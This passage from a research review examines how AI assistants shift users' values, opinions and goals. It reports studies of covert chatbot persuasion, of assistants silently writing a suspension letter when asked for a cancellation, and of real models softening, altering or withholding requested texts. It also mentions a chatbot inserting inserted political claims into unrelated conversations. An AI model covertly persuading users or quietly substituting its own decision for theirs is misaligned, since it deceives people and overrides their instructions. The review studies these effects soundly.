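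That effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Nearly all of it came from higher scores for self-enhancement; people didn't report caring much less about others. Their advice also shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, so they had drawn on it. How much they liked or trusted the model didn't predict how far their scores moved.

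By the third dilemma, the people who had talked with a chatbot no longer differed reliably from those who had read the fixed text. About a third of this narrowing came from a rise in personal focus among the readers, and the rest from a fall among the chatbot users. Rahman and colleagues describe the shift as temporary, which fits the idea that a conversation brings some values to the front of a person's mind without changing their long-term beliefs.

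The design leaves some doubt about what caused the shift. People who talked with a chatbot spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and a live conversation could raise considerations that the fixed text left out. Rahman and colleagues also didn't score which option the advice favoured, so a participant might have briefly cared more about ambition and still told the person to stay with their partner.

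### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments presented people with the relevant topic and measured the result within about an hour. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a biased assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, once participants were used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

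For one group, the chatbot began to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was meant to do this only in passing, when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, each person in one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

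Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% range from about zero to 0.069. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a referendum, the shift was 1 percentage point, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

One reason for the gap is that participants seldom saw the covert argument. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it relates to many everyday subjects, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and some suggested topics to the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention, and the subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

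Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Scaling up the estimate to account for people the argument never reached gives only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

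The comparison also favours the open conversation because participants answered the questions about basic income straight after it, whereas some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks before. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or 0.14 after scaling. Velez and colleagues caution that this 24-hour comparison isn't causal, since people who discuss the economy on a given day may differ from those who don't.

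A side experiment suggests that assigning people a topic to discuss makes a large difference. In the third week, before the main trial began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to the rest. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found for the same topic with autocomplete. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.10 remained. A change of opinion on a specific subject can therefore outlast the session, even though the shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured did not outlast the next task.

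Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, so ordinary users might be less alert.

### From a biased assistant to an ordinary one

Researchers use strongly biased assistants because a weak bias would take far more participants to detect. Jakesch and colleagues assigned opposite biases at random, so they could show that the assistant caused the difference in people's posts and opinions. This result is directly relevant to deliberate manipulation. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Naaman told Scientific American that explicitly built-in bias had become "a very plausible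 scenario".

It is weaker evidence of how much ordinary assistants change people's views, because that depends on how strongly their defaults favour one side. Few unmodified assistants would take the same side in 86% of their sentences about social media. Ordinary assistants also adapt to the user. GPT-3 did so until the researchers added their second hidden instruction, and Blevins and colleagues found that newer models pick up the style of the person they are answering. A writer with a firm opinion will therefore tend to get suggestions that support it. The default has more influence when the writer hasn't yet decided what to say, which is how many of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed had started.

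People may follow some defaults more than others. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, gave 414 people text suggestions that either followed or contradicted gender stereotypes. The stereotypical suggestions biased their writing, but the anti-stereotypical ones didn't reliably correct the bias. If this holds more widely, defaults that match what people partly expect will influence them more than defaults that don't, and a company couldn't undo the effect just by reversing the default.

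The experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues are better evidence about ordinary use, because neither gave the assistant a side to argue. They found a change in writing style and a brief change in values. Both were small and covered single sessions, while a real default can influence the same person every day and millions of others in the same direction. Repetition might add to the effect, but the weekly surveys in the eight-week trial showed no sign of opinions drifting further.

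In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, writers set down their own opinion before they edited the AI's version. The autocomplete experiments on social media and public questions didn't record what people meant to write before they saw suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues came closest by measuring opinions weeks in advance, but knowing someone's opinion on fracking doesn't reveal what they planned to write about it. The researchers also set the topic, so the experiment couldn't show whether people's goals changed. Scoring posts as for or against also misses changes within a side. Someone who planned to defend social media because it had helped a lonely brother, but accepted a suggestion about small businesses instead, would count as unaffected because both arguments are in favour.

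## How goals change after the output arrives

A user can check a finished draft against what they had in mind, but the draft can also become their new standard. The woman with the eulogy may notice a wrong date or a missing grandchild before she notices that the hedge is missing, because a conventional eulogy has a place for dates and grandchildren. If she ends up wanting a conventional eulogy with the date corrected, the draft has helped change her goal.

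### Standards that shift during grading

This also happens to people who judge outputs as part of their job. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to set up automatic checks on a model's outputs. All nine use language models in commercial products. Most worked with a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They listed criteria for a good output and marked some outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that agreed with their marks.

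The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out many of them by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two participants, for example, at first failed any output in which an extracted entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

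Some of this change is plainly learning. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag from a tweet and sometimes gave only the name, as in "Nike" for "#Nike", and had to decide which was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. The participant had never considered the question, so there was no earlier standard for the model to displace.

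Loosening "all" to "most" is harder to classify. The two participants may have realised that their rule was stricter than the task needed, or they may have settled for what the model could do. One way to find out would be to show them an output that met the original rule. If they clearly preferred it, they had settled. Shankar and colleagues didn't try this, and they watched each person for only about an hour. The marks were also an imperfect record of what people wanted, since one participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier marks.

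Some designers now build tools around criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a scoring tool that helps users derive their criteria from examples instead of asking for a full list at the start. This suits people who can't say what they want until they see it. But it leaves no record of what users wanted before they saw the outputs, so nobody can tell later which criteria they already had.

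Standards can also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and can vote that both are bad. They used only models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs of models that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters, whom the site identified by network address, also became harsher over time. People's preferences between the models held steady, since in 2024 the stronger model in each pair still won about the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

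Chen and colleagues think that people judge an answer against everything they have seen from AI, so their standard rises as models improve. This is evidence against the idea that users settle for whatever they get, though the votes can't show whether people demanded more or just got better at spotting flaws. But the models still set that standard, so a user might come to expect far more graceful eulogies and never notice that the hedge is missing.

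### Requirements that start with a draft

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) traced how goals develop in 638 conversations that users had shared publicly, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used AI models to break each goal into requirements small enough to check. For example, a plan for a day in Manhattan might require a rest stop after lunch. They recorded who introduced each requirement and what had led up to it.

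By this measure, the assistants accounted for 11% to 26% of the goal shaping, depending on the type of task. They rarely influenced the overall aim and contributed more to the specific requirements, especially in programming and data analysis.

Assistants also influenced requirements that users introduced themselves. Kim and colleagues examined 30 of these requirements. In 60% of cases, the user asked for something further after the assistant delivered a draft or other material. In another 10%, the assistant had steered the conversation, for example by offering options. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that users get more ideas from looking at a draft than from an assistant's explicit suggestions.

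Like the Midjourney prompts, these logs can't show whether the ideas were new to the user. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes interactions that reveal a goal the user already has from those that help create it. In its notation, $G_0$ is the goal a user first states and $G_t$ is the goal they implicitly endorse after working with the AI for some time. The two could differ in either case. Path dependence, where people who start with similar goals end up with different ones because they saw different proposals, would be stronger evidence that the interaction helped create the goal. If the drafts had only revealed what people already wanted, their order should matter much less.

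The first draft may have the most influence. Mikeda cites research in which people settled early on the kind of solution the AI suggested first and were reluctant to challenge a good first output. Accepting a good first draft is reasonable for someone with a deadline, but a bad draft of the eulogy might serve the woman better, because she would go back to her father's letters.

### A cancellation letter that didn't cancel

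In these studies, users could at least see that the output was a proposal. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what people do when they tell an assistant to carry out one decision and it writes a text that carries out another, without saying so. The 360 participants, all American adults who had used AI chat tools, played someone managing a $10,000 investment in a startup. They ranked their three best reasons for backing it, wrote a letter with an AI assistant to persuade six other potential investors, and sent it. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All of the participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement giving a reason, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

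Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies and randomly assigned each participant one of six replies to this instruction. The table shows what participants sent and how many named suspension when Yang later asked what they wanted in the end.

| Assistant's response | People | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation | Named suspension afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 60 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
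| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's top reason for investing | 62 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Reopened the decision without citing the earlier conversation | 60 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view | 61 | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 57 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change | 60 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

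Yang calls the swapped letter *artifact substitution* because the assistant wrote the kind of text the user had asked for but put a different decision in it, keeping the investment pending instead of cancelling it. The full letter appeared in the chat, with nothing marking it as different from the request. Participants couldn't edit it, but they could send it, hold it or ask for changes. Those who said it should announce an exit got a proper cancellation, but those who asked only for a change of tone or wording got a tighter version of the suspension.

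Of the 60 people who received the swapped letter, 45 sent it, seven sent a corrected cancellation and eight sent nothing. In total, 52 sent a letter, compared with 53 in the group whose assistant had complied. But the rate of *faithful enactment*, where the action finally carried out is the one the user instructed, was only 11.7%, compared with 88.3% in the other group.

When the assistant questioned the decision openly, or offered to give its view, fewer people sent anything, but everyone who did sent a cancellation. The drop may be partly because these participants had to repeat their instruction before they got a letter.

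Yang preregistered the experiment but excluded 125 people who took part during a technical incident, when completion times were unusually short. Including them makes little difference. The rate of faithful enactment with the swapped letter is then 11.2%.

### Whether the senders changed their minds

Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 named suspension as their final intent and 11 still named cancellation. The letter may not have changed the goals of all 34, because 26 of the 60 people with the compliant assistant also named suspension without ever seeing a suspension letter. In the group with the swapped letter, 42 of 60 named suspension, including eight who hadn't sent the suspension letter. If the two groups were equally likely to change their minds without the swap, the swap changed the answers of about 16 people.

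The compliant group's answers also cast doubt on the question. Only seven of its members sent nothing, so at least 19 must have sent a cancellation and then said that they wanted a suspension, compared with 11 people who did the reverse. The question may have made suspension seem like an attractive compromise, or those who switched to it may never have cared much about withdrawing. All 360 participants had chosen to withdraw, which suggests that the story largely determined their choice.

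Yang asked about intent only after people had sent their letters, so the answers can't show when anyone's intent changed. One participant may have read the suspension letter, found it sensible and sent it, which would be ordinary goal revision. Another may have skimmed it, sent it and later given an answer that matched the letter. The 11 who still wanted a cancellation are the clearest cases of people acting against their own goal, but even they may have noticed the wording and sent the letter anyway.

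Participants given the swapped letter didn't see it as opposition, whatever they noticed about it. They rated the assistant as questioning their decision about as little as participants given the compliant letter did (2.57 against 2.52 on a seven-point scale).

People can miss a swap of this kind. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. Four times per person, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. But Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text and had no particular view about it. Yang's had just given an instruction that the letter contradicted, so they had a better chance of noticing, though it isn't clear how many did.

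People also don't always correct the changes they notice. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, the writers who preferred AI versions of their opinions objected to many of the distortions. To test whether writers were unaware of the problem, the researchers warned some of them, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. The writers seem to have accepted some distortion in exchange for clearer writing. Some of Yang's participants may have made a similar trade-off, accepting a suspension because a letter was ready to send.

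The investment was also fictional, and participants received $3 for taking part. Someone with $10,000 of their own at stake would presumably read the letter more carefully, though people approve many routine emails with less care.

Real models do make such changes. In Yang's earlier Study 2, a program played an executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. It discussed the decision with each of six models for ten rounds, then requested a text that went against the position they had reached, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. The models produced a usable text in 197 of 270 runs, and 71 of those texts contained changes the executive hadn't requested. Most of these changes left the decision intact and softened the message, for instance by adding an apology. Yang audited only texts that followed a long conversation, so some of the apologies may be what models put in such letters by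 default.

In another scenario, a simulated founder concluded that the company should stay private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the models wrote an email announcing only a pause or delay in the stock-market listing, much like the swapped letter. They wrote the email as asked in nine runs and withheld it in the other 45. Both scenarios deliberately set a new instruction against a long conversation, so these numbers don't measure how often assistants alter ordinary emails.

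### What coding students said they wanted

In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) followed people working on their own projects, whereas Yang gave participants a decision to carry out. For four months, computer science students in teams of four to eight built a web application with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4. Before each conversation, they had to state their intention by choosing from a list that included generating code, debugging and asking about a programming language, or by writing their own.

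The researchers randomly assigned each team one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version was an ordinary chatbot. The "context" version received the student's stated intention as background information. The "proactive" version suggested follow-up questions, proposed better prompts and gave advice. Two of the researchers then read 45 conversations from each group and decided which intention best fitted each prompt.

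More than half the prompts departed from the stated intention in 35.6% of the control group's conversations, 37.8% of the context group's and 26.7% of the proactive group's. This is weak evidence that the proactive assistant kept students on track. The proactive group had 12 such conversations and the control group had 16, a difference of 9 percentage points with a margin of error of about 19 points. Wittig and colleagues compared the number of matching and departing prompts across all three groups and found no significant difference (p = 0.069).

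In about a quarter of conversations, the first prompt didn't match the student's stated intention, before the assistant had produced anything. These students may have picked the wrong label or not yet known what they wanted, a difficulty Subramonyam and colleagues call the gulf of envisioning. Among all conversations that departed from the stated intention at some point, the median first departure was at the second prompt, right after the assistant's first answer.

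Students who said they wanted to generate code often went on to ask about the programming language. Moving from one activity to the other is hardly a change of goal. A student who asks for a login page and then asks what one of its lines does still wants the login page, and probably understands it better. Wittig and colleagues also didn't let students change their stated intention during a conversation, because they wanted students to start a new conversation whenever their intention changed. Many students evidently continued the same conversation, as most people would, since a new one would have lost the context.

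Conversations averaged three or four prompts, so two follow-up questions could be enough to put a conversation in the "more than half" category. The percentages show that a label chosen at the start poorly predicts what people go on to ask. To show that the chatbot drew a third of the students away from what they wanted, the researchers would have needed each student's stated goal.

### Goals written by an AI

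An assistant can also write a user's goals. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. One group then wrote three personal goals. For the other group, GPT-5.2 wrote three goals for each participant based on what they had written, and participants retyped them word for word. Both groups' goals were supposed to follow the common SMART checklist: specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound.

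The AI's goals met the checklist much better, averaging 4.69 out of 5, against 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. An AI judge gave these scores, and human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90 goals. But participants felt less attached to the AI's goals. On a seven-point scale, they rated their commitment at 4.53 and their sense of ownership at 4.19, compared with 6.05 and 6.22 among people who had written their own. They also agreed less that the goals reflected what they truly wanted.

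Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of their three goals, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. Those who wrote their own also remembered their goals better, although the AI's versions contained more memorable details such as numbers and deadlines.

Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ownership, arguing that the work of deciding on a goal and putting it into words makes it feel like one's own. In their statistical analysis, ownership accounted for about a third of the difference in whether people acted. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their general ability to achieve things, who may also be the most likely to ask an AI for help with goals.

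However, the AI chose the goals as well as wording them. Someone who wrote about a difficult year at work and a sister they rarely saw might have received a goal about exercise. People who chose their own goals could also pick something they were about to do anyway, which would make it easier to report progress two weeks later. An experiment could separate the effect of choosing a goal from the effect of wording it by having all participants choose three topics and having the AI write the goals for only half of the participants.

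Participants also could not reject or edit the AI's goals, although people using a chatbot at home normally can. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who change half of a suggested goal and adopt the rest. It does show that people can accept a well-written goal, and even retype it, without coming to want it very much. A researcher who treated the retyped text as each participant's stated goal would have been wrong about what many of them wanted.

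### Revising an intention on purpose

A change in the user's goal may sometimes be desirable, though so far it has looked like something to guard against. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that designers of image generators care too much about giving people exactly the picture they had in mind. Someone who asks for "a Founding Father" or "a migrant" may have a stereotype in mind. The researchers therefore built an interface called Agonistic, after a political theory that treats conflict over meaning as a normal part of democracy. It finds contested Wikipedia pages related to the prompt's subject and offers several competing interpretations, each with a reason. The user must choose one, and can edit it, before seeing the full set of images.

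Twenty-nine students each made a collage of ten images of a subject involving people. They started with a plain image generator and then tried to improve the collage with three other interfaces, in varying order. One was Agonistic, another suggested more detailed versions of the prompt, and the third silently rewrote the prompt to make the people in the images more diverse. The researchers coded what participants said as they added each image.

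People had already intended to make 98% of the images they added with the plain generator, 95% with silent rewriting, 90% with detailed suggestions and 67% with Agonistic. Of the images added with Agonistic, 19% expanded people's original intention and 4% led them to see a mistake in it or change it substantially. Most of the rest reminded them of something they had forgotten. One participant had pictured the signing of the Declaration of Independence as a group of white men around a table. After Agonistic offered an interpretation based on Haiti's declaration, the participant realised that many countries have one and said, "I was so narrow-minded in my approach."

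The setting encouraged people to change their minds, because the researchers had designed Agonistic to challenge expectations and told participants to improve a collage they had already finished. The interpretations also came from a language model, so participants were still choosing from what software offered them, though they felt free to refuse. One participant who had asked for "an Arab person" thought the collage was missing a Sudanese Arab, then decided not to add the image because it felt unfamiliar.

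Silent rewriting did much less to change people's intentions, and Shaw and colleagues' participants felt less in control with it than with the plain generator. They often rejected its images as inaccurate, particularly for historical subjects, whereas most of Yang's participants sent the letter containing hidden changes. One likely reason for the difference is that an unexpected face in a picture is easier to see than an unexpected clause in a business letter.

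Agonistic also left the original intention available. To add a new image, participants had to remove one from the collage, so they compared the new idea with an old one before choosing. This comes close to an *endorsed change*, one the user still approves of after comparing the original goal with the revised one. Yang's participants never had that choice, because the suspension letter replaced the cancellation they had asked for. If the woman with the eulogy had compared both speeches and picked the smooth one, it would be hard to say that the assistant had taken anything from her.

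Many users also push back against a draft without a special interface. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) studied about 250,000 writing sessions from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4o to label what users did after their original request. Users commonly restated or elaborated on the request, asked questions about the text, asked for more versions, changed the style or added content. Each of the most frequent follow-ups appeared in roughly 18% to 30% of sessions. Users rarely praised or complained explicitly, so they mostly showed what they thought of a draft by asking for a different one.

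When users added content, it was usually something only they could know, such as their skills for a cover letter, personal stories for a speech or their own plots for fiction. This is good evidence that people don't simply adopt the first draft. In these cases, reading the draft seems to have reminded them of what it lacked, as when a user reads a standard eulogy and then tells the assistant about the hedge.

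Restating a request is more ambiguous, because a user may be explaining the same goal again or asking for something easier. Mysore and colleagues kept only sessions with at least two user messages, because they wanted to study follow-ups. This requirement and a restriction to English reduced the Bing sample from 20.5 million sessions to 2.8 million before they selected the ones about writing. Their figures therefore exclude anyone who read the first draft, decided it would do and closed the window.

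## Whether users keep adapting: evidence from chat logs

Someone who adjusts their requests a little to suit an assistant in every conversation might be asking for quite different things after a year. Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, so they can't show whether this happens, but chat logs can follow the same people for months. Researchers using these logs have mostly found that people settle into a way of writing within a few conversations and then change very little.

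### Old phrases for new tasks

Zhu and colleagues studied 139,535 conversations that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The conversations come from WildChat, whose creators offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to let them collect the transcripts (*WildChat*, 2024).

The researchers divided the opening message of each conversation into parts, using a scheme from an earlier paper, *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026). The parts are the task, any background material, any role the user gives the model, and the reusable phrasing that is left. In "Please write a Python program that sorts names", for example, "Please" is phrasing and the rest is the task.

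One user began with "Please" and "i need" but, over seven conversations, dropped the politeness and typed bare instructions. The last three tasks had little in common (customer service, a story and an article about markets), but in each the user imposed a preference on the model, demanding "simple words only" and setting a word limit.

To look for patterns across all users, Zhu and colleagues used software to measure how similar the texts were. Each person's phrasing and tasks became more alike from one conversation to the next. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's conversations and repeated the calculation, the trend almost disappeared, which is good evidence that each person's requests become more uniform over time.

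They also counted how many types of task and phrasing each person had used, treating anything sufficiently different from that person's earlier messages as a new type. They did this for 2,032 people who had been active for at least 15 days and had started at least ten conversations. After $i$ conversations, the average numbers were close to

$$N_{\text{tasks}} = 0.645\,i + 0.898 \qquad\qquad N_{\text{phrasing}} = 1.004\,\ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450$$

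By the twentieth conversation, this comes to about 14 types of task and 3.5 types of phrasing. (The paper's "log" is taken here to mean the natural logarithm, which correctly gives one type of phrasing after one conversation.) At that point, about two in three conversations bring a new type of task, but only about one in twenty brings a new type of phrasing.

The phrasing curve is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than it looks. Someone choosing at random from a fixed set of phrases would also produce new ones less and less often, because fewer would be left. Zhu and colleagues ran the shuffled comparison on the similarity between neighbouring conversations, not on these counts. The counts mainly show that people use few phrasings, and it's hard to say whether 3.5 is unusually few without knowing how many ways the same people start an email.

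Zhu and colleagues call this an "agency paradox" because a chatbot accepts any message, yet users try few ways of writing one. They suggest that this tolerance is part of the cause, since a vague prompt usually gets a passable answer and the user may assume the AI can't do better. They didn't compare the chatbot with a stricter interface, so this remains a guess. Repeating a phrase also limits a user little if the phrase introduces a new task two times out of three.

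The comparison between users bears more directly on conformity. Their phrasing did not become more alike, as it should have if they had all been adapting to the two models that everyone in the sample used. Each person instead settled into their own habit. The average distance between different people's phrasing stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one person's neighbouring conversations was between 0.08 and 0.11.

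This may be because chatbots understand almost any phrasing, so users have little reason to converge. Midjourney users, who got better pictures from certain stock phrases, did use those phrases more as they worked on a picture. The comparison also covers only phrasing, so people's tasks may still have become more alike.

### What the first five conversations predict

Zhu and colleagues picked 13 words and phrases, such as "please", "help" and "can you", and checked whether people who used them in their first five conversations kept using them. People who wrote "please" early on wrote it in 29% of their later conversations, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Early users of the 13 expressions were between 5.7 times ("I") and 49.4 times ("hi") as likely as other people to use them later. For a comma or the letter "b", which have little to do with how someone addresses a chatbot, early users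 were a little over twice as likely.

The obvious explanation is that polite people say "please" in their first conversation and in their fiftieth. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a regression that gives each person their own base rate for each word, and they still found large effects of early use. But early use of "please" and a polite temperament are both fixed for each person, and the regression separates them only by assuming they are unrelated. It therefore can't show that the early conversations created the habit.

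People who varied their phrasing more at the start kept using the chatbot longer. An increase of 0.01 in the average distance between someone's first few phrasings went with roughly 5% to 6% more days of use. Experimenting may have helped people find uses for the chatbot, or people with many uses for it may have had more reason to experiment. Either way, the people who varied their phrasing least tended to leave early, so long-term logs contain relatively few of them.

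Users' habits did change in some circumstances. People worded requests for emotional support quite differently from their other requests, more so than for any other kind of task. Changing models also seems to have affected phrasing. For 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the researchers compared the last few conversations with GPT-3.5 and the first few with GPT-4. Phrasing differed much more across the switch than it had among those last GPT-3.5 conversations.

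Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration. The comparison shows that phrasing changed, but not that it became more varied, because swapping one fixed phrase for another would produce the same result. These people also chose to switch, perhaps because they had new kinds of work to do. Jahani and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their image experiments by randomly assigning people to models, and people still wrote differently for different models.

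### Newcomers to Bing Copilot

Prompts on a service can change over time because its users change their habits or because different people join. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) could distinguish these explanations because their Bing Copilot records tracked individual users. They studied 11,905 people between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had used the service in the previous three months so that most of the sample would be new to it. They included about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day to 50 or more. GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation.

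Across Copilot as a whole, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. These figures alone do not show that people learned to ask for more ambitious things.

Individual users changed about a third as much as Copilot usage as a whole. Their sentences became 6% to 10% longer over their time on the service, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. Hicke and Tomlinson trace the larger, service-wide changes to newcomers, who used Copilot differently from the start. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times the size of the individual changes and were also present from people's earliest conversations.

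The Copilot results also make it more plausible that new users account for much of the change Šekrst and Karlić found in ChatGPT prompts between 2023 and 2025.

Evidence that people improve with practice has a similar weakness. Anthropic (2026) reports that more experienced users of its assistant, Claude, attempt higher-value tasks and succeed more often. According to the news site PPC Land, people with at least six months' experience still succeeded more often after Anthropic accounted for the task, model, country and type of use. But the conversations came from a single week in February 2026, so Anthropic was comparing different people. People for whom Claude worked badly may have stopped using it before their sixth month.

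Hicke and Tomlinson found one change that resembles request narrowing. They divided each person's active days into quarters and counted the different purposes and subjects in each. The counts fell by about 10% to 30% from the first quarter to the last. Some people may have stopped asking for things that Copilot did badly. Others may have tried many uses at first and kept the two or three they needed. The counts would also fall if people held fewer conversations on their later active days.

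This result does not necessarily conflict with the steady growth in tasks that Zhu and colleagues found, because Hicke and Tomlinson used nine broad purposes and thirty subjects, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted much finer differences between tasks. Someone who asks for a different work email every morning keeps adding tasks in Zhu and colleagues' count, even though the broad purpose stays the same.

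Small average changes can also hide larger individual ones. As Hicke and Tomlinson point out, the average might hardly move if some people became more ambitious while others gave up on difficult requests.

Completion rates can also mislead because a better model may attract harder requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example in which two models both give a usable answer to 90% of routine requests, but one often gives an excellent answer, which encourages people to ask for something difficult next. In the second round, the better model succeeds 72.2% of the time and the weaker one 83.3%, because the better model now receives mostly difficult requests. Copilot's users could likewise have asked for harder things without any rise in completion. The completion labels were also unreliable, as two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on only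 62% of the conversations. Li's example also illustrates that adaptation can expand requests. If the woman with the eulogy had once received an excellent funeral reading from an assistant, she might have trusted it with the hedge.

### How unusual WildChat's users are

Much of what researchers know about everyday prompting comes from WildChat, because companies rarely publish their chat logs. Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on a larger version of the dataset and found that its users were far from typical. Even among people who used the service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations and programming 14.5%, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for the same group on Copilot. WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, probably because WildChat offered its free chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that attracts people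 who already know a lot about AI.

In WildChat, light and moderate users chatted for more purposes and about more subjects over time, and heavy users showed no significant change. The fall in variety on Copilot in 2024 may therefore not be a general tendency.

Automated use is another difficulty. In the full WildChat collection, 39% of conversations begin with a block of text that also opens at least 99 other conversations, and many of these seem to come from programs. The most common blocks mostly date from after September 2024, by which time the sample used by Zhu and colleagues had ended, but a popular one for writing Midjourney prompts is older. Any such templates left in their sample would look like user habits that had stopped changing.

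WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so someone who moves between home and work can appear as two users, and a household can appear as one. If an experienced user reappears under a new address, their settled phrasing will look like a newcomer's.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) provides the best evidence in these logs for continuing pressure from the model. The researchers measured how varied the ideas were in users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. They then looked for sudden bends in the trend when WildChat switched to a newer version of GPT, because most other influences change gradually. The trend bent downward at all three switches they could examine.

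The results for individuals are less clear. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after controlling for time, language and other factors, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers describe the evidence as early and say they aren't certain why variety drops when a new version arrives. These results are a reason to keep looking for slow changes in what people talk about, which a study of phrasing would miss.

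### Rewriting a story

Models have strong defaults in fiction, so it should be a good place to find users drifting towards them. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, collected 275,635 story prompts from WildChat and grouped those that were versions of one another into 24,291 "edit trees", in which each prompt branches from the most similar earlier one. Half the trees contain three prompts or fewer, but the largest has 1,811.

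A language model labelled each of the 165,846 edits. About 40% changed the plot, and about 15% changed only the wording. In their prompts, users added or extended material in 45% of edits and removed it in 11%. Prolific users count most in these totals, and one of them seems to have produced 5,560 trees.

The researchers also checked whether this editing made the stories more distinctive. For 600 trees, one per user, they compared the first prompt and story with the last ones on the deepest branch, measuring how unusual the vocabulary was compared with other users' stories. The prompts didn't change on this measure, and the stories became slightly more unusual. If users had been giving in to the model's defaults with each revision, both should have become more ordinary.

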